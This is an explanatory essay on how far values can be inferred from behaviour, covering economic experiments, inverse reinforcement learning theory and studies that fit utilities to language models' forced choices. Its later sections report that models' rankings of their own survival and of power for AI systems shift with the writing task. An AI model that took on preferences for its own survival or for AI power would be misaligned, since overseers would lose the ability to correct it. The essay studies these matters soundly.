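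Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk included both motives in a 2019 study. They had 174 students make 117 choices about money for themselves and another person, and make them again three months later. In some of the choices, the other person had first done something kind or unkind. They found three types of people. About 40% were strongly altruistic, about half moderately altruistic, and about 10% disliked being behind but were otherwise selfish. Almost everyone clearly belonged to one type, and the types were stable over the three months.

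Knowing a student's type also helped to predict what she did in further games, in which people could trust, reward or punish each other. But using each student's own parameters instead of the average for her type improved the predictions only slightly or not at all. This is compatible with Glöckner and Pachur's finding that individual parameters helped to predict choices between gambles, because that study compared individual parameters with a single set for everyone rather than with a few types.

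The success of the three types supports a utility model, but it depended on far more evidence than an observer usually has. Bruhin and colleagues had more than a hundred choices from each student, made in situations designed to separate motives that often lead to the same behaviour. They could also use the other students' choices to work out which types to look for. Someone who has seen a person make only a few generous choices would have trouble telling a strong altruist from a moderate one, or either from a person returning a favour.

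## What behaviour in one environment can establish about values

More data cannot remove every doubt about what an agent values. Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent does in every state it can reach in one environment may be unable to tell what it is trying to achieve. AI researchers have worked out mathematically what such an observer can and cannot conclude.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for each state or action, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows the behaviour and has to work out the reward. A reward is like a utility that the agent receives repeatedly, so one action can affect all its later rewards.

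The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. An optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

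### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose a mouse lives in a cage with two compartments, one with food and one empty. On each step it can stay or cross. A step on the food side gives it a reward of 1, crossing reduces its reward by an unknown amount c, and its discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees that it always crosses to the food and then stays there.

If the mouse crosses, it loses c now and gains 1 on every later step. Those gains are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If it never crosses, it gets nothing, so crossing is optimal for any c up to 9. A mouse that finds crossing effortless therefore behaves exactly like one that dislikes crossing eight times as much as it likes a step with food.

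The difference matters once the environment changes. Suppose the experimenter now has a 50% chance of lifting the mouse back to the empty side after each step on the food side. A stay with the food is then worth only 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 1.82, and about 1.64 when discounted to the moment of crossing. A mouse with a c of 1 will keep crossing, but one with a c of 5 will stop crossing.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of rewards that fit a policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). When rewards depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

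(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each state. The condition therefore means that the agent could not do better by departing from its policy for one step. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because every action then earns the same total.

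Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that never affects behaviour from ambiguity that a new environment can resolve. If a mouse values food at 2 and crossing carries a penalty of 2, it will behave in every environment like a mouse for which both numbers are 1. The two descriptions differ only in their units, like prices in dollars and cents. Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference either. But a mouse with a c of 1 has different values from a mouse with a c of 5, and a new environment can reveal the difference.

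### Adding environments

Each new environment adds conditions that the true reward must satisfy. If the mouse keeps crossing when the experimenter sometimes lifts it back, c must be below 1.64. If it gives up, c must be between 1.64 and 9. By varying how often crossing works and how often he moves the mouse, the experimenter could halve the remaining range each time and know c to within 0.01 after ten experiments.

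Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of experiments is enough to recover the reward, apart from its units. The one exception is an agent with a constant reward, which may do anything. If the observer can only choose from a limited list of environments, he does nearly as well as possible by always picking the one that adds the most information.

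According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work relied on data from one fixed environment. The work that used several aimed to reproduce the agent's behaviour in those environments rather than predict what it would do in a new task.

Amin and Singh assume an agent that never makes mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider one that chooses by the softmax rule, so that it takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Its choices contain more information, since their frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even so, an observer who knows all the frequencies in one environment can explain them with any reward of the form

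f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s), with the sum taken over all next states s′.

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is how often the agent takes that action there, and λ is the inverse of the softmax precision. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The function v gives the total value of being in each state. The observer can choose any v, and the formula will give a reward that produces exactly the behaviour he saw.

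This means the experimenter cannot separate the reward for an action from the value of where it leads. Suppose a mouse has two rooms and two levers. From either room, the left lever takes it to room A and the right lever to room B. Its precision is 1 and its discount factor is 0.9, and it presses the left lever 73% of the time. It may get a reward of 1 from pressing the left lever, wherever that leads. Or it may get no reward from pressing levers, but a reward of 1.11 for every step in room A, which is worth 1 after discounting. If the experimenter swaps where the levers lead, a mouse rewarded for pressing the left lever will still press it 73% of the time, but a mouse rewarded for being in room A will press it only 27% of the time.

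Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant, as does behaviour under two different discount factors in the same environment. They are concerned that a reward that only reproduces behaviour in the present environment may give false predictions in a changed one, and an observer of human choices has a similar concern.

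These results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment, and that the observer knows its discount factor and how it turns rewards into choices. Both assumptions are strong and may not hold for people. When Yechiam and Busemeyer had the same students play several games, few of the fitted parameters carried over from one game to another.

Behaviour in a second environment may show an observer that their assumptions are wrong. Suppose a mouse crosses in an environment where crossing is worthwhile only if c is below 1.64, then refuses to cross in another where refusing makes sense only if c is above 3. No single value of c explains both choices. Either the mouse's reward has changed or the mouse doesn't plan as the observer assumed, and its behaviour alone may not show which.

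### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who doesn't know how an agent makes decisions. It describes the agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, p(R). The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and shortcuts. The observer sees only the policy.

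Consider a cashier who always returns forgotten change. At least three combinations of planner and reward produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for returning the money | Reward for keeping it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 2 | 1 | Returns it |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −2 | −1 | Returns it |
| Returns forgotten change, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Returns it |

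Three combinations of a reward (what she wants) and a planner (how she acts on it) could explain a cashier's behaviour. She may be getting what she wants, getting the opposite of what she wants, or following a rule without wanting anything. The same is true of any agent. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner's response to it leaves behaviour unchanged, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce any policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward.

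Observing more environments showed how much the mouse disliked crossing, but it cannot distinguish the three cashiers, because they would act alike in every shop. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the cashier's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far an outcome falls short of the best possible one. Whatever a helper does, the cashier might have a reward for which his regret is at least half the largest possible.

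Opposite values can explain the same behaviour even in ordinary people, not only in implausible cases like a cashier who always does what she likes least. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, and whoever has the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief about Bob's hand.

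In real life, we would find out by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that the test relies on many assumptions about how people behave. Looking inside Alice's decision process could also help, if we knew which part represented the cards and which part represented Bob's confidence.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work when inferring values from behaviour. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

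A program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the policy with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no planner-reward pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to describe an agent that follows the policy and values nothing, so this explanation is always among the simplest. So is an agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so any reasonable explanation has an opposite that is about as simple.

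Armstrong and Mindermann add that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complex than these, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The prices alone don't show how much of each was error, or why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

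This part of the argument is a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour it explains and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. For example, the laws of physics may be the shortest description of a record of actual events, even though they also imply what would have happened in experiments nobody ran. Similarly, if a person's brain really contains desires and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour may have to include both. The bare rule would then have to contain the reasonable explanation, so it would be slightly longer.

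The objection does not solve the problem of reversed signs, since "choose the highest" is no shorter than "choose the lowest". Under the usual form of the simplicity principle, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only ten bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1, but there is no reason to expect that difference to favour the right explanation. The brain also may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. In that case, even the shortest program for someone's behaviour would not show which parts of it to count as their values.

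Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Counting the time a program takes to run leaves the bare rule among the best explanations, because following a rule is quick. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the simplest bad explanations, but still allows mixtures in which the agent follows a bare rule in some states and pursues an invented reward in others.

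Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. The shop owner needs only a weak assumption to reject the idea that the cashier always does what she likes least. It is harder to reject the idea that she is following a bare rule, because many people follow rules without thinking about the reasons for them.

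The owner does not need to choose between the explanations to predict what the cashier will do in states where he already knows her policy, because they all imply the same behaviour there. He does need to choose if he wants to help her get what she wants, or to predict what she will do after something changes how she makes decisions.

### Heuristics as planners

The distinction between planner and reward also clarifies how heuristics and utility models disagree. A heuristic describes the planner. Someone who uses the priority heuristic wants more money, as most people do, but chooses between gambles in an unusual way. A situation-specific parameter in a utility model usually describes the reward. The planner always maximises, but what it maximises differs between situations. Both descriptions can fit the same choices, as they did when prospect theory matched the choices of an agent that was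 using the priority heuristic.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest that people have no preferences at all, which resembles the bare rule with zero reward. But someone who uses Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own priority heuristic does want something.

It can be difficult to tell whether a parameter belongs to the planner or to a person's values. The precision in a softmax rule belongs to the planner, since it describes how reliably a person chooses what she prefers, but loss aversion could belong to either. A woman who refuses a coin toss that would win her €150 or lose her €100 may be someone who would suffer more from the loss than she would enjoy the gain, or she may overestimate how bad she would feel. A financial adviser should respect her refusal in the first case and perhaps try to change her mind in the second.

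An observer could let her play the same toss many times for small sums, so that she learned how losing feels. If she then began to accept it, he might conclude that the planner had been responsible for her earlier refusals. But he would be assuming that the practice had corrected a mistake rather than made her mind losses less. Her choices before and after the practice would be the same under either explanation.

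### Wrong assumptions about the planner

An observer has to assume something about the planner, and a wrong assumption can mislead him. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied mathematically how far an agent can depart from a standard planner, such as the softmax rule, before the observer draws false conclusions about the agent's reward.

Misjudging how noisy an agent's choices are, meaning how often they depart from its preferences at random, can be fairly harmless. If a cashier usually returns forgotten money, an observer who misjudges this noise will be wrong about how strongly she prefers to return it, but right that she prefers to.

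Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose a cashier fails to notice the money on the counter 80% of the time during the lunchtime rush, but returns it whenever she does notice. An observer who treats every outcome as a noisy choice will calculate that she values returning the money at ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, relative to keeping it. After a thousand lunchtimes, his estimate will be very precise but have the wrong sign. He will also expect her to return the money 20% of the time on quiet afternoons, when she always notices it and gives it back.

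Armstrong and Mindermann report that Owain Evans and colleagues found that methods that assume people make only random errors will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a warning by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

An observer who is wrong about an agent's patience can also misjudge its values from its choices. Suppose a mouse has a discount factor of 0.5, and crossing to the side with food is worth −2 to it. Each step with food is worth 1, so all its later meals together are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and it stays on the empty side. An observer who believes its discount factor is 0.9 will value those meals at 9 and conclude that crossing is worth less than −9 to the mouse. If he offers it a single meal worth 5 on the other side, he will expect it to refuse, since he thinks the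 delayed meal is worth only 4.5 to it. The meal is actually worth 2.5 to the mouse, which is enough to outweigh the −2, so it crosses.

Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect assumes that the agent does not look ahead. Someone who applied such a method to the mouse with two levers would conclude that the mouse likes the left lever, even if it cares only about room A.

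### When the values are known

Suppose the observer knows exactly what the agent values and that it always chooses what it believes to be best. He may still fail to predict its behaviour in a new environment, because he does not know what it believes will happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much he can conclude.

They assume that the agent has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it maximises expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including the utility, Y, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not the world model. He may assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the results of every decision in the original environment are correct.

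The environment then changes. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every world model that fits the data makes some other decision better. They call it *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all decisions but one.

Their first theorem covers a change that fixes some variable Z at a value z, whatever would normally have determined it. The observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if there is another decision d for which

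L(d) − U(d\*) > 0, where

L(d) = m(d) · q(d) / (q(d) + k(d))

U(d\*) = (m(d\*) · q(d\*) + k(d\*)) / (q(d\*) + k(d\*))

q(d) is the probability, when the agent takes decision d in the original environment, that Z has the value z and the agent has the same information as it does now. m(d) is the average utility in those cases, and k(d) is the probability that Z has some other value. L(d) is the lowest expected utility that a grounded agent could believe d has after the change, and U(d\*) is the highest it could believe d\* has. The data do not show what the agent expects once Z is fixed at z in cases where Z would normally have had another value, so the theorem allows for the worst results from d and the best from d\*.

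Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure has two levels, Z = 0 and Z = 1, and patients fall into five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z = 1 | Ill | Well |
| 2 | Z = 0 | Ill | Well |
| 3 | Z = 0 | Well | Ill |
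| 4 | Z = 1 | Well | Well |
| 5 | Z = 0 | Ill | Ill |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half. The system then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that sets Z to 1. Treatment 1 looks clearly better for these patients.

But 60% of patients would have had Z = 0 without the second drug, and the data don't show what the system expects to happen to them with it. The system could believe that treatment 1 will work only for the 40% who would have had Z = 1 anyway, and that treatment 0 will work for half of those (20% of all patients) and all of the other 60%, for a total of 80%. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. By the same reasoning, the advantage of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer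 can't rule out either treatment.

Here the system wants patients to be well whichever world model it holds, and the observer knows this. The observer is uncertain only about the system's beliefs. An observer who didn't know the system's values might see it choose treatment 0 for patients on the second drug and conclude that it had stopped caring about their health, when it had only expected the drugs to interact differently.

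The original environment would have been more informative if Z = 1 had been more common. With the same success rates among patients with Z = 1, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if these patients made up more than two-thirds of the total. If they made up half or less, he could never rule out either treatment, even if one had always worked for patients with Z = 1 and the other never had.

### Looser assumptions

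Few real agents have perfectly accurate beliefs, and an observer may not know exactly what has changed, so Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under looser assumptions. One treatment's advantage over the other can never be lower than −1, so a lower bound of −1 means the observer has learned nothing about how much worse that treatment might seem.

| Assumption | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
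|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, Z fixed at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs within 0.1 of the true probabilities | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a close substitute for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z = 1 rises to 90% of patients for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |

In the third row, the observer no longer knows the system's values exactly, only that when a patient is well by the recorded measure, the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. Both bounds would fall to −1 if he knew nothing about how the two measures were related, or if the system had information that something about blood pressure had changed but he did not know how.

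Data from more environments tighten the bounds, as they did for rewards. Knowing about causes also tightens them, for example knowing that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause once one accounts for some third variable.

Behaviour is even less informative about whether a system means to be fair. Bellot and colleagues measure fairness by whether the system believes a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. If people in one group have an average utility of 0.6, the system could believe that being in the other group would have changed this by anything from −0.6 to +0.4. The range always includes zero, so we can never prove from behaviour that the system believes it is being unfair. Nor can we show that it believes it is being nearly fair, because the range is always 1 wide.

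### How much the worst case matters

These bounds cover every world model that fits the data and don't indicate which ones are likely. In the medical example, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If every value in that range were equally likely, there would be a two-in-three chance that the system would choose treatment 1. A doctor who knew how the drugs worked, and that the system had learned from the same textbooks, might be almost certain that it would. She could well be right, but her confidence would come from the textbooks and not from the system's past choices.

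People use this sort of knowledge all the time when they judge one another. An owner who sees his cashier return €10 does not seriously consider that she hates returning money and always does what she hates, because he has known many people and none of them was like that. The impossibility results show that watching her could not have given him a reason to ignore this idea. They do not show that he is wrong to ignore it.

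In other ways, the theorems overstate what an observer can learn in practice. They assume he knows an agent's whole policy or the exact probability of every result, but a researcher studying real people may have only a few dozen choices from each person. The encouraging results about several environments are at least as idealised as the discouraging ones, because they assume that the agent's reward never changes and that the observer already understands its planner.

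Researchers who build systems to infer values therefore narrow the possibilities in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of the values that matter in a setting. Its method learns how to measure each value and how much weight each agent gives it. The researchers tested the method in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road network, correlations between the values made it harder to learn how much weight an agent gave each one.

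Starting from a list of possible values makes the problem manageable, but the answer depends on what is on the list. Suppose a driver avoids main roads because she once had an accident on one, and the list contains only speed, comfort and fuel use. If the side streets also use less fuel, the method may conclude that she cares about saving fuel. It would then predict her routes well in that city, but badly in a city where the main roads used less fuel.

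## Language models' choices when the surrounding task changes

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can answer thousands of questions with no memory of its earlier answers. So a researcher can ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes, ask the same questions as part of a different task, and see which choices change.

### Fitting utilities to pairs of outcomes

In a forced-choice test, a researcher describes two outcomes to a language model, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asks which it would prefer. The model must answer "A" or "B". The researcher repeats the question many times, swaps the order of the options half the time, and counts how often the model chooses each outcome. "Preferring" an outcome here means only choosing it more often.

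Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, turned such counts into utilities with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies at random from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

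P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% when the two means are equal and approaches 100% as x moves further ahead. The formula does much the same job as the softmax rule, but it allows answers about some outcomes to be noisier than answers about others.

Suppose that every variance is 0.5, so that the square root equals 1. If a language model chooses a cure for a disease over $5,000 in 84% of its answers, the cure's mean utility is 1 higher than the money's. If it chooses $5,000 over a coffee mug in 69%, the money's mean utility is 0.5 higher than the mug's. The cure's is then 1.5 higher than the mug's, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the cure over the mug 93% of the time. The researcher can check this by asking the model to choose between them. If it chose the mug as often as the cure, no set of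 utilities could match all three results.

Mazeika and colleagues ran this kind of check on 23 language models with a list of 500 outcomes. The list makes 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked the models to choose between the outcomes in 8,965 of them, 20 times per pair. They then fitted utilities to the answers and tested them on other pairs. For GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the new pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers.

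More capable models had more coherent preferences. The accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, and their utilities were more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

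Mazeika and colleagues also calculated how much of one thing a model would exchange for another, by fitting a curve U(N) = a · ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If one country's curve is ln N and another's is ln N − 2.3, then one life in the first has the same utility as about ten in the second. They found that for GPT-4o, one life in Japan had roughly the same utility as ten in the United States.

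"Utility Engineering" tested whether the utilities it inferred from language models' choices depended on the prompt. It translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long records of software repairs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But nearly all of these checks changed the wording, not the task. The pairs of options held out when fitting the utilities were also new questions in the same situation, so they show little about how well the utilities would predict choices in another one.

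### Five writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same but changed the surrounding task. In four versions, the language model had to make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before answering. The fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models of different sizes from the United States, France and China.

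Trhlik and colleagues' first experiment responded to a claim by Francisco Kerche and colleagues that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North (the richer countries). The models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and the other two were about democracy and life expectancy. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each pair of writing tasks, making 300 comparisons in all. The difference was statistically significant in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The rate was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the other two questions.

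They repeated the experiment on one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B, with paraphrased instructions and with different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Changing the task had made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons for this model, again 37%. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is the 5% expected by chance. On matters of taste, countries moved by an average of about one place in 15 between tasks. When only the wording changed, they moved by an average of about a third of a place over all six questions.

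The shifts also went in the same direction for every model. Compared with its average over the five tasks, each model ranked southern countries higher in the vlog script and northern countries higher in the neutral version. On matters of taste, Llama-3.3-70B placed northern countries an average of 2.7 places ahead in the neutral version, but only 0.7 places ahead in the vlog script. Someone who had tested it only with the neutral version would have expected far more favouritism towards northern countries in its vlog scripts than it showed.

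A statistically significant difference can be small. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different answers about life expectancy in six of ten comparisons between tasks, although the question has a correct answer. In the detailed results, its consistent answers named the same winner every time for all pairs of countries except Saudi Arabia and the United States. All six differences therefore seem to come from this one close call. So the 37% measures how often the task made a detectable difference, and is little evidence of how much the model's view of the world had changed.

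### Stable at the top, unsettled within categories

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, many of them similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. The list was short enough for Trhlik and colleagues to ask about every pair, and they fitted separate utilities for each task.

The broad order hardly changed. The rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. A nuclear war stayed near the bottom of the list whether the model was writing for a teacher or for Reddit. Within this order, though, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and some categories were much less stable than others:

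| Category | Average change in rank, out of 50 | Changes that were significant | Average rank correlation within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals saved from death | 3.1 | 34% | 0.92 |
| Human lives, by region | 2.9 | 24% | 0.88 |
| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% | 0.94 |
| Power and freedom for AI systems | 2.7 | 19% | 0.96 |
| Money gained or owed | 2.1 | 20% | 0.94 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.96 |

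Trhlik and colleagues emphasise that human life and self-preservation, two of the categories that matter most for safety, were among the least stable. The instability is clearer for human life. The self-preservation category has only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in exactly the same order in every task. Only their position relative to the other categories changed. The human-life category contains seven versions of preventing one death, which differ only in the region, so their utilities may be close enough for a small change to reorder them.

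Some of the shifts would still worry anyone who relied on a single test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script, and for none in the other three versions.

The Reddit version had the largest effect. Rank changes were 39% larger in comparisons that involved it than in the others, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it raised the ranking of outcomes in which the model owes money. The neutral version was the second most unusual of the five, so it was not a natural midpoint for the writing tasks.

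The most capable model appeared to be the most sensitive to the task, but this depends on the measure:

| Language model | Country comparisons that shifted | Rank changes that were significant | Average change in rank | Median change in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 12% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 17% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 of 60 | 29% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
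| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 18% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |

The rankings of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed by as much as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but far fewer of the changes were statistically significant. Llama's answers were less consistent, which makes real shifts harder to distinguish from noise. Greater capability may therefore have made the task's effect on rankings easier to detect without making it larger.

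### How far exchange rates moved

The last column of the table shows how much exchange rates changed between tasks. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. They calculated each pair's rate in all five tasks and divided the largest by the smallest. For the median pair, averaged over the five models, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. For one pair in ten, it was at least 22 times.

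The extreme figures arise partly because small changes in a denominator near zero can greatly change a ratio. Suppose that a cure for a disease has a utility of 2 in two tasks, while receiving $1 has a utility of 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. The ratio falls from 20 to 10, although the only change is 0.1 in the utility of $1. Noise would also produce a gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates, even if the task made no difference. The paraphrase and temperature tests covered only the country rankings, so it isn't clear how much of the 2.47 is due to noise.

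These ratios also differ from the rates in *Utility Engineering* because they compare utilities rather than the quantities a model would trade. Trhlik and colleagues write that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double between tasks, because the ratio of a life's utility to that of $1 million or $100 million changed 1.89-fold at the median. But utility does not rise in proportion to money, so the monetary equivalent could have changed by much more. For example, if $1 million has a utility of 1 and $100 million a utility of 1.5, then a life whose utility rises from 1 to 1.5 goes from being worth $1 million to being worth $100 million, while the ratio of its utility to that of $1 million rises by only half.

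An observer can be fairly confident about which of two very different outcomes a model will choose in a new task, but much less confident about how much of one it would give up for the other. Decisions about budgets or medical priorities usually depend on that trade-off.

### Single items and priced pairs

The amounts models give can also be inconsistent when the task stays the same and only the form of the question changes. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of what someone wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for a single item. They also showed the models two priced items and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be equally happy with either.

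If one utility function produces both of a model's answers, the second can be calculated from the first. Suppose the model's first answer is that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B. A costs $350 and B costs $200, so A would leave her $50 better off and B $100 better off. The price of B could therefore rise by $50 before she stopped preferring it. If the model answers $20 when asked directly for that amount, its answer is $30 less than the first one implies.

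A single disagreement could be due to chance, so Ford and colleagues asked each question many times and compared the averages. They let each item have any value and assumed only that each dollar of price reduces utility by the same amount. Large inconsistencies remained in all three domains, particularly between the two types of question, and the researchers concluded that a single utility function cannot faithfully summarise the judgments.

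The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the result isn't about their own values. But it shows a limit of tests that look only at the order of preferences. A model could rate A as worth $10 more than B, B as worth $10 more than C, and A as worth $100 more than C. It would pass a test of transitivity because its preferences never run in a circle, but no set of dollar values could fit all three amounts.

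### Time preferences

How much a language model discounts the future also depends on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to 60 months, and found that a hyperbolic curve described GPT-4o's choices well. On this curve, a reward r after t days is worth r / (1 + kt), and a higher k means less patience. They excluded models without a consistent curve from the main analysis.

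Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire designed for people and found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of humans. People had a discount rate (k) of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them now. With a k of 0.004, it would be worth about $89. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters became less patient and the version with 8 billion became more patient, so predicting the effect on one from the effect on the other would have given the wrong direction.

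They then gave the smaller version a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With no deadline, its preference stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. When the prompt set a deadline of between one and five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option in 47–53% of cases. It was mostly choosing by the options' position, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. Testing for position effects only without a deadline would have wrongly ruled them out.

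This failure was common. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, met the deadline in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to use an all-or-nothing rule that failed at longer deadlines.

### Whose preferences are they?

A cashier who helps a customer write a letter of complaint may call a late delivery an outrage without minding it herself. Similarly, a language model that writes a Reddit post could be producing what it expects a Reddit user to say. If so, the experiments with writing tasks measured what the model expects different authors to say, and its own values, if it has any, may not have changed.

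The design of the experiments gives some support to this objection. The "I" in a vlog script is the user who will deliver it. If all five models had learned how people talk in vlogs from similar text, that would also explain why they all shifted towards southern countries in that task. Trhlik and colleagues reply that their experiments never gave the model a different persona, unlike experiments that tell it to play a conservative or a nurse. But they acknowledge that they did not separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in what it inferred the user expected.

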